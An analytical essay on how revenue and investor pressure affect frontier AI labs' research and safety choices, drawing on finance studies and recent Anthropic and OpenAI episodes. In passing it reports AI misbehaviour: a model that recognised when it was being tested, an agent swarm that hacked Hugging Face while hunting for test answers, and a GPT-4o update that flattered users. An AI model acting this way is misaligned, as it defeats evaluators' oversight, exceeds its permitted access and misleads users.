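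The filter is therefore better evidence that profits can fund safety than that customers demand it. Anthropic can spend money protecting strangers because customers pay it for other things. Since the November listing, public shareholders also have a claim on that money. In *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), legal experts told NPR that commercial demands could now cloud decisions that might hurt the share price, such as delaying a risky model.

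### How much compute goes to safety

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, reports that safety accounted for 6% of research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI agents. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment (making models behave as people intend), interpretability (studying their internal workings) and evaluations as examples of what counted as safety.

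Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Safety research also tends to need less compute than a large training run, so safety's share of researchers could be larger than its share of compute.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources went to safety monitoring, but neither figure includes the compute that serves customers, and monitoring is only one kind of safety work. The 6% is an average that includes the agents' 12%, so the share for all other research must have been lower than 6%. If agents had used a quarter of the research compute, for example, safety would have received 4% of the rest.

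Even a small share can be a lot of money. If half of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to research, and the July week was typical, safety compute cost about $270 million in six months. Both assumptions are guesses, but that amount would be far beyond a university laboratory's budget. The company would have spent nearly $16 on compute for other research for each dollar it spent on safety compute.

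If a company devotes a constant share of its research compute to safety, whether its growth makes AI safer depends on the kind of problems safety researchers face. Suppose its spending on research compute grows from $100 million to $1 billion, and 6% always goes to safety. Safety compute rises from $6 million to $60 million, while the rest rises from $94 million to $940 million. The extra safety compute should help researchers get through a fixed list of problems faster, but they may be no closer to catching up if each advance in capability brings new problems.

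Anthropic's prospectus gives investors little reason to expect safety's share to grow. According to Hindustan Times, the company describes safety work, which competes with model development for compute and staff, as "resource-intensive" and its returns as unclear. It does not say how much it spends on safety. Managers find it easier to defend projects with predictable returns, so safety is at a disadvantage whenever money or compute is short. In the September post, Anthropic wrote that it would expect its measurements to shift if companies coordinated on the pace of development. If it meant to include the safety share, competition is probably holding that share down.

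A higher percentage would not necessarily mean more safety, however, because researchers disagree about what counts as safety research. Anthropic considers the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback to be safety research, even though it also made models more useful and valuable. Westover and Sheffield (2026) worry in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that companies would relabel their work if rules limited compute for capabilities. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research escape the limit. Anthropic follows the same principle for work that serves both purposes equally, but its own staff decide which projects those are.

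### Learning from gradual release

OpenAI makes a related argument for selling models early. It says that releasing a series of gradually better models gives society time to adapt and lets users find faults while the stakes are still fairly low. On this view, selling models also serves safety, because each release brings in information as well as money.

Anthropic's prospectus partly supports this. The company warned investors that training can give a model abilities nobody planned for, and that staff may discover them only once customers are using it. Tests can also mislead. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that the testers told OpenAI they could not say whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. Millions of users may well reveal behaviour that a few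 testers missed.

Release is a good way to find faults that a company can repair afterwards, such as wrong answers or clumsy refusals, but a bad way to discover that a model can help someone build a weapon. It also can't prevent accidents that happen before release. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for answers to a test, with no customer involved. Society also needs enough time between releases to adapt, which is hard to reconcile with the "continuous and overlapping" schedule that Anthropic described to investors.

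In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) applies the same approach to safety rules. He argues that companies should adopt rough commitments early and improve them with experience, because waiting for mature research could take decades. He suggests that critics pay less attention to weak justifications and more to how often companies revise their rules and whether they settle the open questions. This is a sensible way to start, but a company under commercial pressure can use a revision to remove commitments that have become expensive.

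### Influence on rivals and governments

The best example of a safety practice that spread is the published safety framework, in which a company lists the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the protections it will then require. Anthropic announced plans for public commitments of this kind in March 2023 and published its first policy that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, credits all three companies as pioneers.

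The order fits the idea that Anthropic set an example, but governments were pushing in the same direction. Britain asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and the Seoul AI summit recommended safety frameworks in May 2024, the same month Google DeepMind published its own. A 2025 California law, SB 53, made such frameworks compulsory for large developers, so compliance with it is weak evidence that companies are following Anthropic's example. But Amodei includes SB 53 in his list of costly choices, and if Anthropic's support helped to pass the law, the law is partly a result of the company's influence.

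More recent disclosures are no easier to attribute. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected AI behaviour, and Anthropic released its compute figures the next day. The announcements came too close together for either company to have simply copied the other, and both followed a summer in which incidents with AI agents had alarmed the public.

Publishing a framework does a company little commercial harm. Holding back a model does much more, and 80,000 Hours argues that each week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers. Anthropic's influence depends on having those same things, so it has a reason to avoid precautions that would lose it the lead, and rivals have the same reason not to copy them. The influence argument is therefore most believable for practices that do little commercial harm and weakest for a slowdown, which might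 matter most.

Companies can also follow one another towards weaker rules. In 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally when it rewrote its safety policy in 2026. Anthropic was supposed to lead by example, but it made its change after OpenAI, although the timing doesn't prove that it was copying OpenAI.

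Commercial success has not given Anthropic much power over the US government either. When Amodei called for regulation and a broader slowdown in September 2026, President Donald Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules, Ghaffary reports. Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, the chief executives of OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that companies would pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta recommended independent evaluators and advisers.

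Anthropic has also used its access to lawmakers in ways that worry people who want stricter rules. It shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden a significant part of state AI law. thezvi considers the bill stronger than an existing proposal in some respects, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

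## The case that revenue is not the main driver, or slows frontier research

Critics of commercial pressure and defenders of Anthropic's strategy agree that revenue has a large effect on frontier AI. People who doubt this make two claims. One is that companies would keep advancing AI anyway, because of belief in the technology, scientific ambition, rivalry between founders and competition between the United States and China. The other is that selling products slows frontier research by taking up staff and compute.

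The two claims are independent. If companies would race regardless of revenue, removing revenue pressure would change little. If product work slows frontier research, removing the pressure could speed that research up, the opposite of what most critics of commercial pressure want.

### Progress before there was revenue

OpenAI presented its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, when it had almost nothing to sell, and opened a paid service for developers the next month. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2 a year earlier, and it could pick up a new task from a few written examples, which smaller models did poorly. Other developers also made advances without sales. DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 with a program it never sold, and Anthropic trained the first Claude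 before it had a product.

But OpenAI still needed money. It set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, presumably expecting a return. GPT-3 is therefore good evidence that a company can advance the frontier before it has customers, but not that it could do so if nobody expected it to get any.

Compute costs have also risen. Outsiders estimated that training GPT-3 took several million dollars' worth of compute, which one wealthy backer could have covered. Few backers could cover the billions that Anthropic now spends on compute every few months. Even if ambition still motivates people to build better models, it no longer explains how they pay for them.

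### Belief, rivalry and national competition

People who expect AI to match human researchers within a few years have a reason to hurry regardless of sales. They may want to take part in the discovery, or to make sure that someone they trust gets there first. This reason becomes stronger as AI helps its own developers more, because a small lead might then become a large one.

Rivalry between founders is visible in how the companies began. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly as a counterweight to Google. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. All of these founders hired researchers before they had anything to sell. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, distrust alone can raise a team's enmity, meaning its dread of a rival's success, just as lost sales can. But founders who distrust each other now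 also compete for the same customers, so outsiders can rarely tell which motive led to a particular release.

Governments wanted a lead in AI before it earned much revenue. China's government published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. National competition better explains why governments hesitate to slow companies down than why a company starts a particular training run. Executives also have a commercial reason to mention China, since doing so helps them oppose rules that would delay their products.

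Chinese developers provide some evidence that sales are not essential. The hedge fund High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, which released its R1 model for free download in January 2025 and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1. But DeepSeek was catching up with a type of model that OpenAI had already released, which is usually cheaper than developing one first.

### A company with nothing to sell

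Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and led its superalignment team with Jan Leike, left in May 2024. In June he launched Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In its launch statement, the company said it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. It promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" and a business model that would protect safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressures.

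The founders evidently thought that product schedules interfere with research, but the company also planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. A founder can therefore reject commercial pressure and still want to move quickly, as people who stress non-commercial motives would expect.

Hetzner (2024) pointed out that Safe Superintelligence had not made clear how it would pay its bills and earn a return for its investors. In *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked whether the founders objected only to short-term pressure and meant to "profit immensely" from AGI later. A company without products depends on its investors' patience, so Safe Superintelligence has only postponed revenue pressure. Its launch statement is evidence of what experienced researchers believed about products,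 but it doesn't establish whether a laboratory without products does better research.

### Researchers who leave, and some who return

Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 after nearly seven years. He had helped build GPT-4 and ChatGPT and led the team working on reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. He told colleagues that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. A few days later, he told Core Memory that he had found it hard to keep doing risky, pioneering work there.

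*OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, The Decoder's account of that interview, gives a partly commercial explanation, that measures such as user growth take priority over risky fundamental research. The Decoder reports that Tworek also criticised the large companies for all developing nearly identical technology, which he thought pushed researchers towards short-term wins. He left about a month after Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, which fits the commercial explanation.

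Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving* relays another explanation, reported by Wired, that Tworek left after OpenAI sided with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in a dispute over research direction. Both accounts may be true. A chief scientist with limited compute has to turn down some projects, and may reject them because they seem commercially useless or because he doubts they will work. Tworek was well placed to see that OpenAI discouraged certain research, but his account of the reasons is less certain.

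His own career also counts against a simple version of the claim. He worked on the OpenAI reasoning research, code-named Q* and Strawberry, that became the o1 model. OpenAI pursued that research while ChatGPT was growing fast, so a company with a popular product can still fund work that might fail. Doing so may be harder once its rivals have products of similar quality.

Some researchers have also returned to OpenAI. In January 2026, three members of the founding team of Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, went back, according to Fortune (2026). Their return shows that OpenAI could still attract researchers. But it is weak evidence that the company had made room for long-range research, because one of the three was to report to Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, and manage the other two.

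### Forrester's forecast

A stock market listing could push an AI company to focus more on products and less on research. Forrester, a technology advisory firm, argued in its June 2026 forecast *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that public investors would force Anthropic to choose between its research plans and its financial results. It predicted that in the near term Anthropic would put lower costs ahead of new capabilities in Claude Code, its programming tool, and expected subsidised prices to end.

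Some of what followed fits the forecast, since the models Anthropic released in November competed on cost and speed. But it released them just before the listing, and business customers wanted cheaper models whether Anthropic was public or not. The September price cut for Opus and the third-quarter loss fit less well. Investors bought the shares despite that loss, so they were apparently willing to pay for growth before profit. By December, Anthropic had been public for too short a time to test the prediction about Claude Code properly.

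### Short-termism in ordinary companies

Forrester's forecast assumes that public investors make managers neglect the long term. Finance researchers have studied this for decades, mostly in companies under pressure to report steady profits.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked financial executives at 401 companies what their company would do if a quarter looked likely to end below its earnings target. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research and development, advertising and maintenance, and the share was 90% among technology companies. Of all respondents, 55% said they would delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value.

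Graham and colleagues also described to the executives a project that would return 16% when investors required 12%. On average, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if their company would still meet analysts' earnings forecast, but at 59% if the project would make it miss by ten cents a share. The 21-point difference is a rough measure of how much the earnings target mattered.

The executives were asked about hypothetical choices, and only about a tenth of those approached took part. The 80% figure covers cuts to research, advertising or maintenance, so it includes executives who would cut only advertising. Later papers often report that 78% would sacrifice value to hit a target, but that figure is the share who would sacrifice value to keep earnings smooth. A stock market listing may not be the main reason companies cut discretionary spending, since 86% of the small group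 of private companies would also cut it.

*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compares firms that completed a stock market listing with firms that filed for one and then withdrew. Weak firms might be more likely to withdraw, which would bias the comparison, so Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing. A market fall makes withdrawal more likely but should otherwise have little to do with a firm's research over the next five years. His data covered nearly 2,000 companies between 1985 and 2003 and about 40,000 patents, according to Andrews (2013).

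Going public reduced the average number of citations per patent, a measure of a patent's importance, by about 40%, but did not change the number of patents. Companies seem to have chosen safer projects. Andrews reports that inventors were also about 18% more likely to leave, and that the quality of patents from those who stayed fell by 48%.

One possible reason for the fall in companies' own innovation after listing is that managers feared for their jobs. The fall was larger where the chief executive did not also chair the board and so had less protection from shareholders. But the money raised may also have let companies concentrate on selling what they had already invented. *IPOs and Innovation* (Bernstein, 2012) warns against concluding that listing harms innovation overall, since public companies also hire new inventors and buy technology from others. Bought patents made up almost a third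 of their portfolios within five years of listing.

*Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) studied 545 cases between 1950 and 1970 in which US regulators or a stock exchange pushed a company to report more often. It matched each company with one of similar size and industry that did not change its reporting, and compared the changes in investment. For example, if investment fell from 10% of assets to 8% at the first company and from 10% to 9.5% at the second, the estimated effect would be a drop of 1.5 percentage points.

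Kraft and colleagues found that companies forced to report more often cut fixed investment by 1.5 to 1.9% of total assets a year, from an average of about 9%. The fall lasted at least five years and occurred mainly in industries where investments pay off slowly. Sales growth and productivity then fell, which suggests that the companies had given up good projects as well as wasteful ones. The study lacked usable data on R&D, but *Financial Reporting Frequency and Corporate Innovation* (Fu, Kraft and colleagues, 2020) counted patents from the same period. Companies forced to report more often lost about 1.9 patents and 20 citations compared with similar companies.

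Chief executives' pay can also create short-term pressure. Companies often pay them in shares or options that they can sell or exercise only after a set date, when the award vests. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) used US pay disclosures from 2006 onwards to estimate how much of this equity vested each quarter. Boards had usually set the vesting dates years earlier, so current business conditions were unlikely to explain them. When the amount vesting rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, growth in R&D and net capital spending fell by 0.2% of the company's assets a year, or 11% of the average investment rate.

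To test whether boards had timed awards to vest when good projects ran out, Edmans and colleagues looked only at awards at least two years old and found the same pattern. They also tested whether the cuts were efficient, and found no sign that companies became more efficient in other ways. Neither test is conclusive, but both make a short-term motive more likely.

### Studies that find little or no effect

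Britain required listed companies to publish additional interim reports from 2007 and dropped the rule in 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2019), in *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting*, found virtually no effect on investment, including R&D. But by 2010 only 8% of the companies published quarterly sales and earnings figures. Most described their business in words, so investors had no profit figure to react to. The British result therefore doesn't refute the American one, though it suggests that reporting dates alone are unlikely to reduce investment. Fu and colleagues also cite a study of Singapore that found no fall in investment.

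*Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, an experiment on investment decisions, found that frequent reporting made participants' choices only modestly more short-term. *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?* concludes that stock markets punish short-sighted R&D cuts. If so, managers may make such cuts because their pay depends on earnings, even though shareholders would prefer the research. For an AI company, the terms of executives' bonuses could then matter more than whether its shares trade publicly.

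### Profit pressure and revenue pressure

The American studies are mostly about profit. Under US accounting rules, a company deducts almost all R&D spending from its profit immediately but spreads the cost of a factory over many years. Cutting $10 million of research therefore raises this quarter's pre-tax profit by $10 million if sales stay the same, but it doesn't raise this quarter's revenue.

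Suppose an AI company is considering two projects that each cost $10 million this quarter. Training a model to write better code would bring in $8 million of extra revenue before a rival matched it. A new training method has a 50% chance of bringing in $60 million in three years. The new method is clearly the better investment, because its expected revenue is $30 million, while the coding project would lose $2 million. Yet a manager with a profit target this quarter would reject both, and one with a revenue target would choose the coding project.

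OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly been under the second kind of pressure. Their research also pays off on a different timescale than research in the industries covered by the older studies. A new Claude model can bring in much of Anthropic's revenue within months, and Kraft and colleagues found that companies mainly cut investments with slow returns. Their result gives little reason to expect a revenue target to slow the next Claude model, but more reason to worry about research that might improve a model several years from now.

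The two pressures should therefore affect different kinds of work as follows:

| Kind of work | Profit target | Revenue target |
|---|---|---|
| Making current models cheaper to run | Speeds it up | Speeds it up if lower prices raise sales |
| Improving skills customers pay for, such as coding | Slows it unless it pays off quickly | Speeds it up |
| Training a larger model for release within months | Slows it, because the costs come first | Speeds it up |
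| Developing methods that may take years | Starves it | Starves it when staff or compute is short |
| Safety research that customers won't notice | Starves it | Starves it when staff or compute is short |

A company with reserves as large as Anthropic's could pay for everything in the table, but it couldn't immediately get more experienced researchers or working data centres. A product deadline can therefore still take both away from a long-range project. If fewer people worked on new methods, the damage would be hard to notice at first, because models could keep improving for several years on methods developed earlier, as OpenAI's did after its reasoning research succeeded.

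## Whether revenue targets change what model developers work on

A revenue target affects an AI model only if someone turns it into instructions or rewards for the people who develop the model. Suppose a company plans to double its sales to programmers by December. The head of sales asks for a model that writes better code, and the head of research agrees to have one ready in September. Research managers set a team goal, such as a score on a programming test, and give the team more compute and a few extra people. A researcher on that team works on code because of the sales plan, even if she never sees it.

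Someone can also say no at each of these steps. The head of research may say that September is too early, or that a better general model would help programmers more than a special project.

Rewards can also change what developers work on, without any instruction. A researcher who expects to be promoted for work that reaches customers has a reason to choose such projects. Bonuses could have a similar effect, and so could shares, which make employees richer when investors value the company more highly.

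How strongly revenue targets affect someone's work probably depends on how close that work is to the product. Product staff build the app, the subscriptions and the advertising. Much of the capabilities team works months ahead of any release. Post-training staff fall between the two. After the main training run, they adjust how a model behaves, including its tone and how readily it follows instructions. They change the model itself, but often for a particular product and launch.

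### What is known about pay

Anthropic's prospectus describes the restricted stock units that the company gives employees, which become shares once certain conditions are met. For most awards, the conditions are four years of service and the company's stock market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Anthropic calls the listing a "performance" condition, but it doesn't depend on revenue or model test results. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that Anthropic's 2026 awards to its top executives have the same two kinds of condition.

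Anthropic's pay system leaves little room for individual sales incentives either. Amodei said in 2025 that the company assigns each new employee a non-negotiable level that determines their pay, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's Why Anthropic Refuses to Offer 9-Figure Pay Like Meta*. But fixed levels make promotion more valuable, and Anthropic has not published its criteria for promotion. If managers promote people for releasing models on time, researchers could feel commercial pressure even though their pay is not formally tied to revenue.

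Much less is public about the other companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have not published how they set bonuses and promotions for their model developers, so outsiders can't tell whether researchers there earn more in years when sales meet the plan. Meta reportedly offered one researcher more than $200 million, but outsiders don't know what he had to achieve to receive all of it.

### Shares and staff sales

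Shares are the best-documented link between a company's commercial success and its researchers' personal wealth. On 30 June 2026, outstanding options on Anthropic's shares were worth $98.2 billion on paper, and holders could already exercise about half of them, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, which averaged only $2.89 for these options.

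In April, Anthropic arranged for current and former employees and some other shareholders to sell shares at $25.91 each. It listed in November at $83 a share, and by early December the shares traded about 45% higher. Someone with 10,000 options at the average exercise price would have made about $230,000 before tax in April, $801,000 at the listing price and $1.17 million in December. The filing doesn't show how Anthropic has divided the options among its staff. At least four-fifths of its 5,300 employees joined after 2024, and they probably hold far fewer than earlier hires.

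The rules on when employees can sell their shares give them a reason to watch particular results. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its first results. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* says the second sale can begin two trading days after the results for 2026. Most employees' first large sale will therefore come just after investors have read the fourth-quarter accounts.

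Later sales must follow a plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many employees will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. These rules make it harder to profit from a brief jump in the share price, such as one after a rushed launch.

OpenAI's employees can't sell on a stock exchange, so the company organises sales for them. Each sale has used a much higher valuation than the one before, as Walter (2026), in *OpenAI-Aktie*, reports:

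| Date of sale | Shares sold ($bn) | Company valuation ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1.5 | 157 |
| October 2025 | 6.6 | 500 |
| August 2026 | about 7 | 852 |

More than 600 current and former employees took part in OpenAI's October 2025 share sale, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Those 75 received about a third of the money. They had to have held their shares for at least two years, so the sale mostly rewarded people who were at the company before its recent growth.

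Revenue can affect these valuations quite directly. OpenAI recently reduced both the size of a funding round and the valuation it sought, and Forlini suggests that slowing revenue growth was one reason it was still struggling to raise the money.

An individual researcher's daily work usually has little effect on the value of her shares. Suppose she owns 0.001% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, or $15 million of shares. If her project adds $100 million to the company's value, her shares gain $1,000. If a small team's new model adds 1%, or $15 billion, they gain $150,000. Shares therefore most strongly motivate people who can affect a whole model or its release date, usually managers and a few leading researchers.

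Employees who hold shares also gain from anything else that investors value, including a good safety record. An accident that halved the share price would cost the same researcher $7.5 million. Some of the largest shareholders also plan to keep only a small part of their gains. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025* reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity.

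### A worker with two tasks

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that when an employer rewards only the part of a job it can measure, workers may neglect the rest. For example, teachers paid for their pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity or teaching clear writing, which the tests don't measure.

A simple version of the model fits an AI developer who does capability work, *x*, and safety work, *y*. The company can measure a model's test scores and sales more easily than harm that never happened, so it rewards only capability work. The developer chooses *x* and *y* to make this expression as large as possible:

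*b*·*x* + *s*·*y* − ½(*x*² + *y*²) − *c*·*x*·*y*

Here *b* is the reward for capability work and *s* is how much the developer personally cares about safety work. The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the last. In the final term, a positive *c* means that time spent on one task makes the other harder to fit in.

The developer keeps adding effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it brings. For capability work that happens when *b* = *x* + *c*·*y*, and for safety work when *s* = *y* + *c*·*x*. Solving the two equations together gives:

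*x* = (*b* − *c*·*s*) / (1 − *c*²)

*y* = (*s* − *c*·*b*) / (1 − *c*²)

The table shows the results for a developer whose concern for safety, *s*, stays at 1.

| Competition between tasks (*c*) | Reward for capability (*b*) | Capability work (*x*) | Safety work (*y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
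| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When *c* is 0.5, raising the reward by half doubles capability work and halves safety work, even though the developer cares about safety as much as before. At a reward of 2, safety work stops. When *c* is 0, raising the reward doesn't reduce safety work, because doing more capability work doesn't make safety work harder.

A negative *c* means that the tasks help each other, so a bigger reward for capability work also increases safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback may be an example, since it made models both more useful and easier to control. People who think commercial success helps safety are in effect arguing that *c* is often negative, while critics think it is usually positive. It could easily be negative for some projects and positive for others.

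In this model, a company can protect safety work without cutting the reward. If it hires people who care more about safety, so that *s* rises from 1 to 1.25, safety work returns to 0.67 even with the reward at 1.5. It can also start measuring and rewarding safety work. Holmström and Milgrom suggested giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, which AI companies partly do by having separate safety teams. Separate teams protect safety researchers' time, but they still share compute, and releasing an AI model early leaves less time for testing regardless of who does it.

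The model leaves out the important fact that developers at large companies often can't choose. A developer may find a problem through careful safety work, and a manager may launch the product anyway.

### Injuries at companies close to their forecasts

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel looked for this kind of crowding out in ordinary workplaces, using injury records that the US workplace safety regulator collected from individual sites between 2002 and 2011. They compared companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Managers in the first group are more likely to have strained to reach the forecast.

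Those companies had about one injury or illness for every 24 employees, against one for every 27 at the others, so their rate was about an eighth higher. They also gave employees heavier workloads and made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which can include safety training. The comparison with companies that beat their forecasts easily makes it less likely that strong demand alone caused both the good profits and the injuries. If it had, the most successful companies should have had high injury rates too.

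Caskey and Ozel found a correlation, but they couldn't observe a manager deciding to skip a safety measure to reach a forecast. The companies they studied were also trying to meet profit forecasts, which create a different kind of pressure from revenue targets. The worst failures of an AI model may also be rare, unlike the injuries a factory can count every year.

One result probably does carry over to AI developers. Pressure to meet a target did more harm where companies faced weaker consequences for that harm. The difference in injuries was larger where unions were weak and where a company's insurance premiums depended less on its injury claims.

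### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case at an AI company concerns user approval, which affects revenue but is distinct from it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update caused the model to flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had combined several changes that each looked useful alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

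The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery that might have offset the good results. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call". It then promised to add such tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when test results were good.

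Employees gave The New York Times a similar account. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but managers overruled the team, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes the newspaper's investigation.

This fits one half of the two-task model well. OpenAI could measure how much users liked the update but couldn't measure flattery, and it put the measured quality first. However, staff still did the unmeasured task and reported a problem, but managers gave more weight to the numbers. Adding a test for flattery was therefore a sensible remedy, because it gave staff a number to show managers.

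OpenAI's account doesn't mention revenue. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of the newspaper's investigation, place these events in the context of OpenAI's need to justify its valuation and raise billions of dollars. That pressure was real, but a company without investors could make the same mistake if it judged a model mainly by users' ratings. The case shows that a commercial measure can change how a model behaves, but it concerns post-training and provides no evidence about how OpenAI planned its next large training run.

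### A goal for daily users

In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all OpenAI employees. According to four employees whose account Slashdot quotes, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

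In this case, staff, including people who develop models, clearly received a commercial target in writing. The target was again for user numbers rather than revenue, although more users would normally bring in more subscriptions and later more advertising.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November and described its most widely used version as warmer by default. This fits with the goal having changed the model, but the timing alone doesn't establish it. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* notes that users had complained since GPT-5 came out in August that it felt colder and too cautious, so OpenAI already had a reason to work on its tone. A schedule showing that GPT-5.1's developers changed their plans after Turley's message would be much better evidence.

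### Code red

On 1 December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff to treat improving ChatGPT as an emergency. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" of work on it and for delays to other projects. Invezz (2025) reports that the teams responsible for ChatGPT were to hold daily calls and that Altman encouraged employees to switch projects temporarily if that would speed up the work.

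OpenAI's move to put more resources into ChatGPT is the clearest public example of commercial pressure changing what people at an AI company worked on. Fidji Simo, the company's applications chief, confirmed the move to reporters, and Fortune (2025) described the resources as both staff and compute.

A revenue target would be an odd explanation for what OpenAI chose to delay. The delayed projects included advertising and AI shopping agents, and Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had been counting on several of them to bring in revenue and help it break even by 2030. Altman gave up some near-term revenue to stop users from leaving for Google, whereas a manager who had to meet a sales figure that quarter might have hurried the advertising out. The pressure came from a rival's better model, and revenue mattered mainly because losing users would eventually reduce sales.

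The emergency's effect on the capabilities team is less clear. Most of the improvements journalists listed, such as speed, reliability and personalisation, are work for product and post-training staff. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told a conference audience the company was starting to "push on the rate at which we see improvement in focus areas" within its models. That could include research on new capabilities, but he didn't say which areas he meant or how many researchers had moved.

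The published lists included commercial projects but no safety research. This is only weak evidence that safety work was unaffected, because journalists had a leaked memo about priorities, which would not show whether a safety researcher lost a colleague or some compute to the surge for a few weeks.

OpenAI seems to have treated the code red as temporary. Altman said later in December that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared and that he expected the code red to end in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. Invezz had described the advertising work as paused indefinitely, but OpenAI started selling ads in 2026. By early February, ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, Business Today (2026) reports. The extra work may have helped, but Gemini 3 was also less of a threat than Altman had feared.

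### The timing of GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo, and many people saw it as a response to Google. OpenAI's executives denied this, saying the company was developing several models at once and had worked on this one for "many months", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Simo said the code red had helped with the release but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular".

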